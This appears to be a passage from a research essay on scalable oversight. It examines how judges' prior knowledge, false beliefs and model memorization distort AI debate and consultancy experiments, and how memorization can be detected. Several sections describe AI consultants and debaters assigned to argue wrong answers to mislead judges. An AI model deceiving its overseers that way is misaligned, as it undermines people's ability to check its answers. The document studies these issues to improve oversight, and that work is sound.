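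These results matter for a common test of summaries, in which people read only the summary and then answer questions about the original text. With questions like those in the Nelson-Denny test, college students would score about 45% even if the summary were blank. An experimenter who didn't measure this baseline might attribute that whole score to the summary. The baseline would also be higher for well-educated raters, so the same summary could seem more informative in a study that hired graduates.

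As with the blind test on QuALITY, some of the 45% may come from clues in the options, and one question may give away the answer to another about the same passage. PAR, which publishes the current Gray test, *GORT-5*, states that open-ended questions ensure that answers depend on the passage. Such questions remove the clues in the options, but a child who already knows the fact can still answer correctly without reading the passage.

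### Readers who know the topic

Knowing a topic also helps people take in a new text about it. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) compared this benefit with that of reading skill. They chose 64 seventh and eighth graders and divided them into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Everyone read a 625-word account of half an inning, split into five parts. After each part, the students moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened and then retold it in words. Later they summarized the whole account and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance.

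| | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in summary (of 197) | Importance ratings matching experts' (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 | 7.6 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 | 7.6 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 6.3 |

In Recht and Leslie's study, poor readers who knew baseball retold 66% more ideas than good readers who didn't. At the same level of knowledge, good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers, while knowledge added about 64. The 19-idea difference is 2.7 standard errors, based on the paper's error estimate. Recht and Leslie didn't report a separate test of it because reading ability had no significant effect across all their measures combined. *Some context on context* (2020), a commentary on reading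 research, attributes the study's fame to the surprising finding that background knowledge determined performance and reading skill did not, though the numbers are less extreme than that.

Knowledge of the subject roughly doubled how much students retold, but it raised their agreement with experts about what was important only from 6.4 to 7.6 out of 16. If the same holds for people who rate AI summaries, those who know the subject will be much better at noticing a wrong detail but only somewhat better at telling whether the summary kept the important details. This is an extrapolation, since the students recalled a text rather than rating one.

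Some of what the baseball fans "recalled" may also have been inference. A fan who reads that a batter hit a home run with a runner on first knows that two runs scored, even if that isn't in the text. Similarly, in an experiment where second graders read a passage about spiders, children who already knew a lot about spiders did significantly better than the others on questions that required an inference, but not on questions whose answers the passage stated outright. These inferences help a reader, but a rater who makes them may credit the text with information that came from memory.

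### Imagining not knowing

Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning it, suggests that asking informed raters to judge as if they knew nothing works badly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. People who heard an outcome rated it as more likely, even if it was false. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without this information, they still overestimated what they would have known. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability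 than about 65% of people who don't.

People also find it hard to predict what others will understand, a bias called the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often listeners would name the song. The tappers predicted 50%, but listeners named only 3 of 120 (2.5%). The tappers could hear the tune in their heads while the listeners heard only knocking. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the bias. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber found that trading in a market, where the bias cost money, reduced it by about half.

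Like a tapper who hears the song in their head, a rater who knows a novel may find a summary clear when it would confuse someone new to the story. Hindsight bias can also affect researchers. A researcher who has seen the answer key may find a model's wrong argument obviously weak, and so overestimate how often participants will reject it.

Studies of machine translation allow a more direct comparison, because experts and non-experts have scored the same outputs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from a 2020 competition that crowd workers had already scored. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. This would be expected if experts catch errors that other people miss. But the professionals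 also used a more detailed scoring scheme, so their knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

Some raters firmly hold false beliefs, which can make them reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI debate helps such people. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

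These judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19." Ground truth came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles, which the judges could not see. The judges marked a claim true or false and gave their confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and then answered again. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Each method produced 448 sessions.

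| Accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Before hearing from any AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Across all sessions, mainstream judges started at 63.8% accuracy and skeptics at 60.6%, a gap about as large as its standard error. Rahman and colleagues chose claims on which prior beliefs might matter and matched them to the survey questions each person answered. But believing that the virus was man-made doesn't imply a view on whether men have more antibodies. The experiment therefore compares people with different outlooks, and provides less evidence about people who are wrong about the claims they judge.

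After debate, both groups had gained 7 points and were still about equally accurate, but their accuracy diverged after consultancy. The paper reports that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics, but these figures compare only the final answers. Part of each difference existed before the AI advisers presented any arguments. Comparing changes in accuracy instead gives debate an advantage of 14.4 points for mainstream judges and 2.0 for skeptics. Even the 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the groups in how much debate helped (p = 0.13).

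The way the debate judges were chosen also weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. The researchers picked 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning in those sessions. These 51 were hardly more accurate than the full group before hearing the arguments, but careful and practiced judges may learn more from a debate. The 7-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, although it might be smaller for less careful people.

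### Who trusted the consultant

Mainstream judges became less accurate in consultancy because they followed bad advice. The paper reports results separately by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge already agreed, so readers can calculate how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| Final answer matched the consultant's | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | All sessions |
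|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 86% | 71% | 78% |
| Skeptical judges | 82% | 53% | 67% |

When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 61% of the time and skeptics 39%. The skeptics may have been warier of all advice, including an AI's. The gap would then reflect a difference in trust, which has little to do with whether their beliefs about COVID-19 were true.

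Wariness helped here because the consultant was wrong half the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges followed it at the same rates, mainstream judges would score about 80% and skeptics 78%. Mainstream judges would become the more accurate group once the consultant was right in more than about 81% of sessions. A ranking of raters by accuracy can therefore depend on how reliable the experimenter made the model. The difference between the groups is also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted for repeated sessions by the same person and for some background characteristics, neither method showed a significant difference in final accuracy between mainstream and skeptical judges.

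### Firm mistakes

Sorting individual facts instead of people helps show what false beliefs do. *Learning New Information from Text*, a study of average and poor readers, did this by calculating the chance of a correct answer separately for facts that readers had right beforehand, had wrong, or didn't know. The same reader can then count as informed on one fact and misinformed on another.

A similar analysis is possible with Rahman and colleagues' data because judges gave an answer on each claim and rated their confidence before the AI advisers argued. The table shows how often judges who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

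| Initial confidence in a wrong answer | Corrected after debate | Corrected after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Debate corrected most of the wrong answers that judges held weakly but only a third of those they held firmly. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the firmly held ones, though the difference was not significant. Judges who started out confident and right gave up their answer in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies. Debate's advantage with confident judges thus came from protecting correct answers.

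Confidence may not fully explain this pattern. Some claims are misleading enough that people feel sure of the wrong answer and also find the arguments for it convincing. Researchers could separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the claim by comparing judges who gave the same wrong answer to the same claim but with different levels of confidence.

Firm false beliefs lower measured accuracy and true prior knowledge raises it, so the two effects can partly cancel in a study that recruits people with strong opinions. For example, judges who scored 64% and 61% before hearing any arguments could have known many of the claims and been firmly wrong about others, or they could have mostly guessed.

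The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges who assessed claims about climate change, and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The overall advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate change was presumably closer to 4. The size of the benefit may therefore depend heavily on the topic, even when people hold strong beliefs about both topics.

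### Giving a judge model someone's beliefs

Recruiting people by their beliefs is slow, so Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same kind of sessions. When the debaters also knew these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

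The higher accuracy makes the personas a doubtful substitute for the people they imitate. After debate, a judge model with a persona agreed with the corresponding person on 66.1% of claims, but two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% even if their errors were unrelated. Telling the model what a person believed did not make it judge more like that person in debate, since it agreed with people slightly more often without a persona (67.9%). In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

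Beliefs can also influence the arguments that judges hear. Rahman and colleagues assigned each debater a side in their debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models tend to prefer to defend the position that fits the judge's persona rather than their own prior beliefs. If debaters could choose their sides, a judge with a false belief might hear it defended more often. The models were more persuasive when arguing for what they already believed, which helps a judge only where the model's beliefs are true.

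## Judges who are not allowed to see the passage

The judges in the COVID-19 experiment had heard years of news and argument about the virus before they saw any debates. Other experimenters ask about a text that judges can't read and are unlikely to have an opinion on, such as a forgotten science fiction story. If a judge then answers 80% of the questions correctly, the arguments should be the reason, unless the judge already knew the story or could guess the answers from the questions. Experimenters have checked for these possibilities in different ways, and two experiments with nearly the same accuracy have very different results once we take the checks into account.

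### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. Two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge who can't check most of their claims alone, so each expert has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, judges will usually side with the truth, and training models to win debates will make them more truthful.

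Unlike debate, consultancy has only one expert, whom the judge can question before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) designed it to imitate the worst case of ordinary training with human feedback, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and reward whatever sounds right.

Since consultants argue for the right answer only half the time, a judge who believed them all would score 50%. Consultancy can therefore make a well-informed judge less accurate, so even if judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that doesn't prove debate adds anything to what they already know. Researchers can test this only if they have a blind baseline or some other measure of how accurate the judges were before hearing any arguments.

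### Starting from fifty-fifty

Michael and colleagues used human debaters as the experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY's science fiction stories, and each had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters had the whole story and could quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations. Judges saw only the arguments and the quotations. In an average debate, the quotations covered 3.5% of the story.

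Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started about four months after the debates and the participants changed over time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate (78%) did no better than consultancy (80%). The evidence GPT-4 quoted was less useful, and it was bad at defending wrong answers.

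Besides using obscure stories, the researchers let each person judge only one question about any story. A debate reveals much of the plot, so a judge answering a second question about the same story would have had prior knowledge from the first debate.

Judges also stated how likely they thought each answer was before they read any arguments. In 91% of debates they gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%, and in 97% between 35% and 65%. These figures limit how well the judges could have done blind. Someone who gives an answer a 55% chance, and is right about that chance, will be correct 55% of the time by choosing it. If judges were as confident as these ranges allow, and completely certain in the remaining 3% of debates, their blind accuracy would have been

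0.91 × 0.55 + 0.06 × 0.65 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.57

So debate added at least 27 points, if the judges' stated probabilities matched their real chances of being right. But only the final probability counted toward a judge's score, so some judges may have entered 50% at the start without much thought.

### The same accuracy from different baselines

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on the same kind of questions. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. Judge models were right 76% of the time after debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% in the blind baseline. People were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, respectively.

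Debate therefore raised both groups' scores by 28 points. Because people started higher, this was 70% of their possible gain of 40 points, compared with 54% of the models' possible 52. Judge models that could read the story scored 92.5%, so the models' realistic maximum gain was about 45 points.

The lift for people is less certain than that for models because it compares accuracy on different questions. People judged debates on 47 questions, but the blind baseline comes from 24 others, since nobody could answer a question blind after seeing it debated. The blind test had 480 judgments, but with so few questions, a handful of easy ones could shift the result. If blind accuracy varied across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the baseline would have a standard error of about 6 points. The true baseline could then plausibly be 50% or 70%, which would make the lift 38 or 18 points.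 The estimate from Michael's judges, a blind accuracy of at most 57%, suggests that the 60% baseline is roughly right.

The third experiment started from a much higher baseline. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training both the debaters and the judge, all versions of Claude 2. A debater model wrote an argument for each of two answers and received a reward for convincing the judge model, which learned to predict the correct answer from the arguments. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

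*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also reports training a blind judge on the same training questions without any arguments. The judge scored 67.2% on the held-out questions before training and 67.0% after, while the gain from debate rose from 5.9 to 10.7 points.

To compare these results, suppose as before that judges either know an answer or guess. With two options, a blind baseline b means that they know a share k = 2b − 1 of the answers. Anthropic's trained judge would have known 34%. If it kept those answers right after the debate, its accuracy on the rest, a_U, follows from

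0.34 + 0.66 × a_U = 0.777

which gives a_U = 0.66. The next table does the same for the other results, treating Khan's 48% as no prior knowledge.

| Judges | After debate | Blind baseline | Lift | Estimated accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, judge models | 76% | 48% | 28 points | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% | 60% | 28 points | 85% |
| Anthropic's judge model, before training | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points | 59% |
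| Anthropic's judge model, after training | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points | 66% |

Anthropic's judge models scored 77.7% and Khan's scored 76%, but without the debate Anthropic's would have answered two thirds of the questions correctly, while Khan's would have been guessing. On questions that the judge couldn't answer blind, Khan's scored an estimated 10 points higher. This doesn't show that Khan's method was better, because the experiments also differed in their models, questions and number of rounds. The estimates would also be too low if debate sometimes led a judge to give up an answer it knew.

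Comparing the same judge before and after training avoids part of the problem, since the judge has much the same prior knowledge both times. The researchers chose the 500 held-out questions at random, so some probably concerned stories that also appeared in training. If the judge had picked up plot details from those stories, its blind score should have risen too, but it stayed flat. The gain of 4.6 points more likely came from better arguments or better judging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar gain of 4 points from training debaters, and no such benefit from training consultants.

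### Memory or clues

Khan and colleagues ran the blind baseline partly to find out whether the judge models had been trained on the test. But accidental clues in the wording can also raise the score above 50%, and the score alone doesn't show which was the cause.

One of Anthropic's published debates shows how a judge can guess well without any memory of the text. The question is about the most foolproof way for a US president to carry on an affair. One option is a plan involving an aide's adjoining hotel room, and the other is to get his wife's permission and not worry about the rest. A reader who has never seen the article will probably suspect that such a specific plan came from it, and the plan is the correct answer. General knowledge about presidents and their bodyguards would also help. The article is nonfiction from the 1990s, while Khan and colleagues kept only science fiction so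 that judges couldn't use what they knew about the real world. This difference may partly explain why Anthropic's blind baseline was so much higher.

The human baseline gives some idea of how much clues contribute. Khan's judges are unlikely to have read the stories, so if their 60% was more than luck, it probably came from clues. The best blind model in Pang's original paper scored 43.3% with four options. If it answered 24% of the questions from clues or memory and chose at random on the rest, it would score about 62% with two options. A model from 2021 had probably memorized few of these stories, so this also suggests that clues can raise a blind score to around 60%. The figure for debate experiments may be a little lower, because they use the most tempting wrong option.

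Memory, general knowledge, or a better use of clues could explain the remaining few points of Anthropic's 67%. If the clues followed simple rules, such as that the longer option is usually right, training on 1,586 questions should have taught the blind judge to exploit them, but its score on new questions didn't change. This suggests that either Claude 2 already used the clues it could, or much of the 67% came from somewhere else.

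The right remedy depends on the cause. New answer options can remove clues, but a judge who remembers the story will still remember it. A new story removes the memory problem but may introduce new clues. The cause also determines whether a human baseline can correct a judge model's score. People and models can both use clues, so a human baseline will include some of the clues' effect, but it won't include the effect of a model remembering a story that no person in the experiment has read.

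### Why a score of 50% can hide knowledge

A blind baseline near 50% is reassuring because it shows that judges can't answer many questions from the wording or from memory alone, but it doesn't prove that they know nothing. In Khan's main comparison, the 48% for judge models comes from only 47 questions, so its standard error is about 7 points and a true baseline of 60% would not be very surprising.

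The effects of true and false beliefs can also cancel out, giving an average accuracy of about 50%, as may have happened among the COVID-19 judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured accuracy before and after debates about ten scientific and technological subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In one test they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about the subject in half the cases and a false one in the other half. Before debate, it was right 91.4% of the time with the true belief and 13.1% with the false one, for an average of 52.3%, close to what guessing would produce. After debate the average was 50.8%, and the gap between the two halves was even wider.

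Individual probabilities, like those Michael's judges gave, can rule out this kind of cancellation. If half the judges had been firmly right and half firmly wrong, each would have stated a probability far from 50%, even though their average accuracy was close to 50%.

Effects can also cancel out across questions. Michael's and Khan's teams both used QuALITY's hard subset, which leaves out questions that most people could answer after a quick skim. This removes many questions with helpful clues, but it may favor questions whose clues point to the wrong answer. A judge model could then answer some questions correctly from memory, get others wrong because of misleading clues, and still score 50%.

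The most serious problem is that a debate's arguments can prompt a judge model to recall the story. In a blind test, the question may mention only a character's name, which isn't enough for the model to identify the story. The debate adds other characters, plot events and word-for-word quotations, any of which may trigger recall of the training data. The judge's accuracy would then rise because of recall, but the experimenter would attribute the improvement to the debate. Michael and colleagues warned that the QuALITY stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. That is fine for a debater, which is meant to have access to the story, but it could compromise a judge. A blind baseline can't detect recall prompted by quotations because the judge gets no quotations in that test.

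Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, and did worse when they could argue but not quote. Quotations are the best evidence about a story and also the best cue for remembering it, so the first result could be due to either the evidence or the judge's memory. The second is mild evidence that the judge did not remember the story well. A judge who did would notice if a dishonest debater invented a different plot, but the researchers found that debaters could lie more easily without quotations.

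Gains from a baseline below 50% need to be interpreted just as carefully. In the human part of Carro's experiment, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, and each judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. The 16-point rise in debate is statistically significant, but just over half of it could have come from judges becoming unsure of their false answers and guessing, which would have raised accuracy to 50%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, so the final 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

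### Missing text and missing skill

A judge who isn't shown the story lacks only access to it and could understand it if given the text. People who supervise a very capable model may instead have all the relevant material but be unable to follow it. Success with hidden stories might therefore be weak evidence about whether debate would help them.

There is good evidence that much of debate's benefit comes from finding the right passages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain is evidence retrieval. In a survey of 16 of Khan's human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan's judge models also did better with the story (92.5%) than with a debate about it (75.6%), so lack of access to the story was their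 main handicap.

Researchers can avoid the objection by using a less skilled judge and hiding nothing from them. But then the judge can answer some questions from their own knowledge. Khan and colleagues tried this before they turned to QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than answering directly on nine of ten tests. Using the weaker Claude 2 to judge GPT-4's debates didn't help on MMLU either.

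In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made a larger comparison, running debates on nine tests, three with a hidden text and six without, including MMLU, school mathematics and logic puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged. On the tests with a hidden text, debate beat the blind baseline for every judge model except Gemma 7B, the weakest. All of them did better still when they could read the text.

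On the five text-only tests where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate than when they answered alone. Kenton and colleagues consider the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They conclude that debate brought little or no benefit. On the ninth test, which used images as well as text, debate made no significant difference compared with answering alone (p = 0.11).

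Debate beat consultancy on the text-only tests, though Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a weak standard. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker called the lack of positive results on such tests a little disappointing and asked for more evidence.

Some failures in Kenton's experiment clearly came from the judge's lack of skill. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge had the information it needed but couldn't use it, so better access would not have helped.

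But prior knowledge may also partly explain the weak results, because it shrinks the measured lift. In Khan's first attempts without a hidden text, the judge model's unaided accuracy was above 70% on every test. With two options, 70% means that it knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, so a lift of 10 points on the rest would appear as 6 overall. Kenton's experiment also shows signs of this effect, since stronger debaters raised judge accuracy on the hidden-text tests but hardly changed it on the others. The researchers suggest that judges depended less on what the debaters told them when there was no hidden text.

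Hiding a text from judges doesn't guarantee an information gap. One of the three hidden-text tests that Kenton and colleagues used, BoolQ, asks factual questions about Wikipedia articles. They note that models probably know much more about those facts than about QuALITY's stories, so hiding the article matters less.

Harder questions can create a different problem. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The judge model had plenty of room to improve, but the debaters often lacked the knowledge to make a good case for the right answer.

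Researchers at New York University ran into similar trouble in 2024, when they asked people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs. The judges could read everything and use a search engine, so they lacked only the skill to understand the code. The researchers ran two pilots, each with 10 debates and 10 consultancies, and then dropped the design. On easy functions, the models argued so badly for the wrong output that judges could tell when a consultant was dishonest. On harder ones, the models on both sides made too many mistakes. The researchers concluded from the judges' high accuracy in consultancy that the models weren't deceptive enough to test debate, so they didn't treat the result as evidence against debate.

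One judge in the code pilots reported working through a function step by step and reaching an answer without help, so recruiting non-programmers did not guarantee that judges would be unable to solve the problems themselves. The pilots compared only debate and consultancy, so they don't show how often judges could have answered alone.

A good test of debate needs questions that the debaters can answer but the judge can't, and that still allow a plausible case for the wrong answer. Questions about a long story hidden from the judge meet these conditions because the debaters can look up the answer and find misleading quotations in the text. Without a hidden text, experimenters need debaters who are much more capable than the judge.

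Recent judge models often have too much prior knowledge for this setup. Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few members of the public would know, but five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got 85% to 93% of the questions right before any debate and without an assigned belief. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). A judge model that gets 85% of two-option questions right can answer about 70% of them without guessing, so a lift of 10 points on the rest would raise its overall accuracy by only 3 points.

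The same experiment shows that judges don't always stick to the answers they know. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 72.3% before debates between copies of the far stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and 47.5% after them, which is no better than guessing. The estimates in the table above would be wrong for such a judge, since they assume that a judge who knows the right answer before a debate still gives it afterward.

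Elasky and colleagues found a larger difference in ability. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge model, which saw the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the consultant argued for its own solution, so it never had to defend an assigned wrong answer.

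The researchers measured how many problems each model could solve alone. They scored judging as the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing wrong ones, so that a judge couldn't score well by accepting every solution.

| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain over consultancy (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
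| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, although nothing was hidden from them. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was smaller (7.3 points) but still significant. A critic can therefore help a judge who lacks skill, which answers part of the objection.

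How well a judge solves problems alone doesn't predict whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of its problems and Qwen3.5-35B could solve most, yet debate helped them equally. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Because solving a problem and checking a solution are different abilities, the more useful baseline in this kind of experiment is how well the judge evaluates a solution before hearing any arguments about it. With only five pairs of models, this explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis.

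## Models that remember the source

In a debate about a hidden story, the debaters need to know the story, so only the judge's memory can spoil the result. Many other evaluations test whether a model can read a text and report on it accurately, and in those the model's memory can spoil the result too. For example, a prompt might contain a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and ask the model to answer questions about it, supporting each answer with a quotation. Raters check the quotations, then accept or reject the answers.

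A model that remembers the novel can start from the right answer and pick out a sentence that fits. Because the quotation is genuine and the answer is correct, the rater accepts it. The researchers may then conclude that checking quotations helps people supervise how a model reads, even though the model hardly needed to read anything. With an unfamiliar novel, the model might misunderstand a scene and quote a real sentence that doesn't support its answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether raters would notice.

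### Raters can gain accuracy without judging better

Let m be the share of the model's answers that are correct. Raters accept a share c of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones. They are right whenever they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is

m·c + (1 − m)·(1 − w)

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, accepting an answer meant agreeing with the AI consultant. For mainstream judges, c was 86% and w was 71%; for skeptical judges, c was 82% and w was 53%. Suppose judges like these evaluate a model that answers 90% of questions correctly on a test it remembers and 70% on a new one.

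| | Remembered test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of mainstream judges | 80.3% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of skeptical judges | 78.5% | 71.5% |
| Answers that mainstream judges accept | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Share of those accepted answers that are wrong | 8.4% | 26.1% |

The model's memory raises the accuracy of mainstream judges by 11 points and of skeptical judges by 7, although neither group changes how it judges. The increase equals the change in m multiplied by c + w − 1. If raters reject wrong answers as reliably as they accept correct ones, c + w is 1 and the model's memory doesn't affect their accuracy. Memorization therefore inflates an oversight method's results most when its raters accept too many answers.

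A developer who tracked only the raters' approval rate would see almost no difference between the two tests. But about a quarter of the answers that mainstream judges accept on the new test are wrong, compared with a twelfth on the remembered test.

When a model remembers the test, the people it assists look better compared with people working alone and worse compared with the model, as they would with any more accurate model. Mainstream judges score 1 point below the model on the new test and 10 points below it on the one it remembers. The calculation assumes that judges accept answers at the same rates on both tests, but they might grow warier of a model after seeing it make more mistakes.

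### Detecting memorization

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for the texts used in a test, but most companies don't publish this data. Short matches may be common phrases, and a search for long exact matches misses translations and reworded copies.

Finding a text in the training data also doesn't prove that the model remembers it. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes the novel *Sandman Slim*. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, none of the tested models could reproduce even 0.4% of that novel. Searching the training data for a book can also miss passages that the model does remember. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a 2017 book by Ta-Nehisi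 Coates. These were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama, and they probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

Without the training data, researchers can measure how predictable a model finds a text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and perplexity summarizes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually follow. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

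perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, and 20 if it gives every token 5%. Unusually low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text before.

Small differences in perplexity matter a great deal over a whole passage. If the model gave each correct token a 90% probability, it would reproduce a 50-token passage exactly only about once in 200 tries (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). The book researchers counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model would reproduce it at least once in 1,000 tries, which requires a perplexity of about 1.15 or less. They checked this threshold on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a perplexity of about 2, which means the model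 would reproduce it less than once in a quadrillion tries.

The main weakness of perplexity is that stock wording, such as the copyright notice, is predictable even in a book the model was not trained on. Researchers therefore need similar new texts for comparison. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing tests, describes a check that needs no new texts because it compares a test with a shuffled copy of itself. A model that was not trained on the questions should not assign their published order a higher probability than any other order. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which companies often keep private.

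Perplexity is also the wrong measure for evaluations of summaries, because it reflects how well a model predicts a novel's sentences rather than whether it knows the plot. A model trained on study guides and reviews of a novel may know the whole plot and still have high perplexity on the text, which evaluators could mistake for evidence that the novel is new to it.

### Filling in a missing name

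In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) devised a test that needs neither the training data nor the model's probabilities. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other names, removed the name and asked the model to fill it in.

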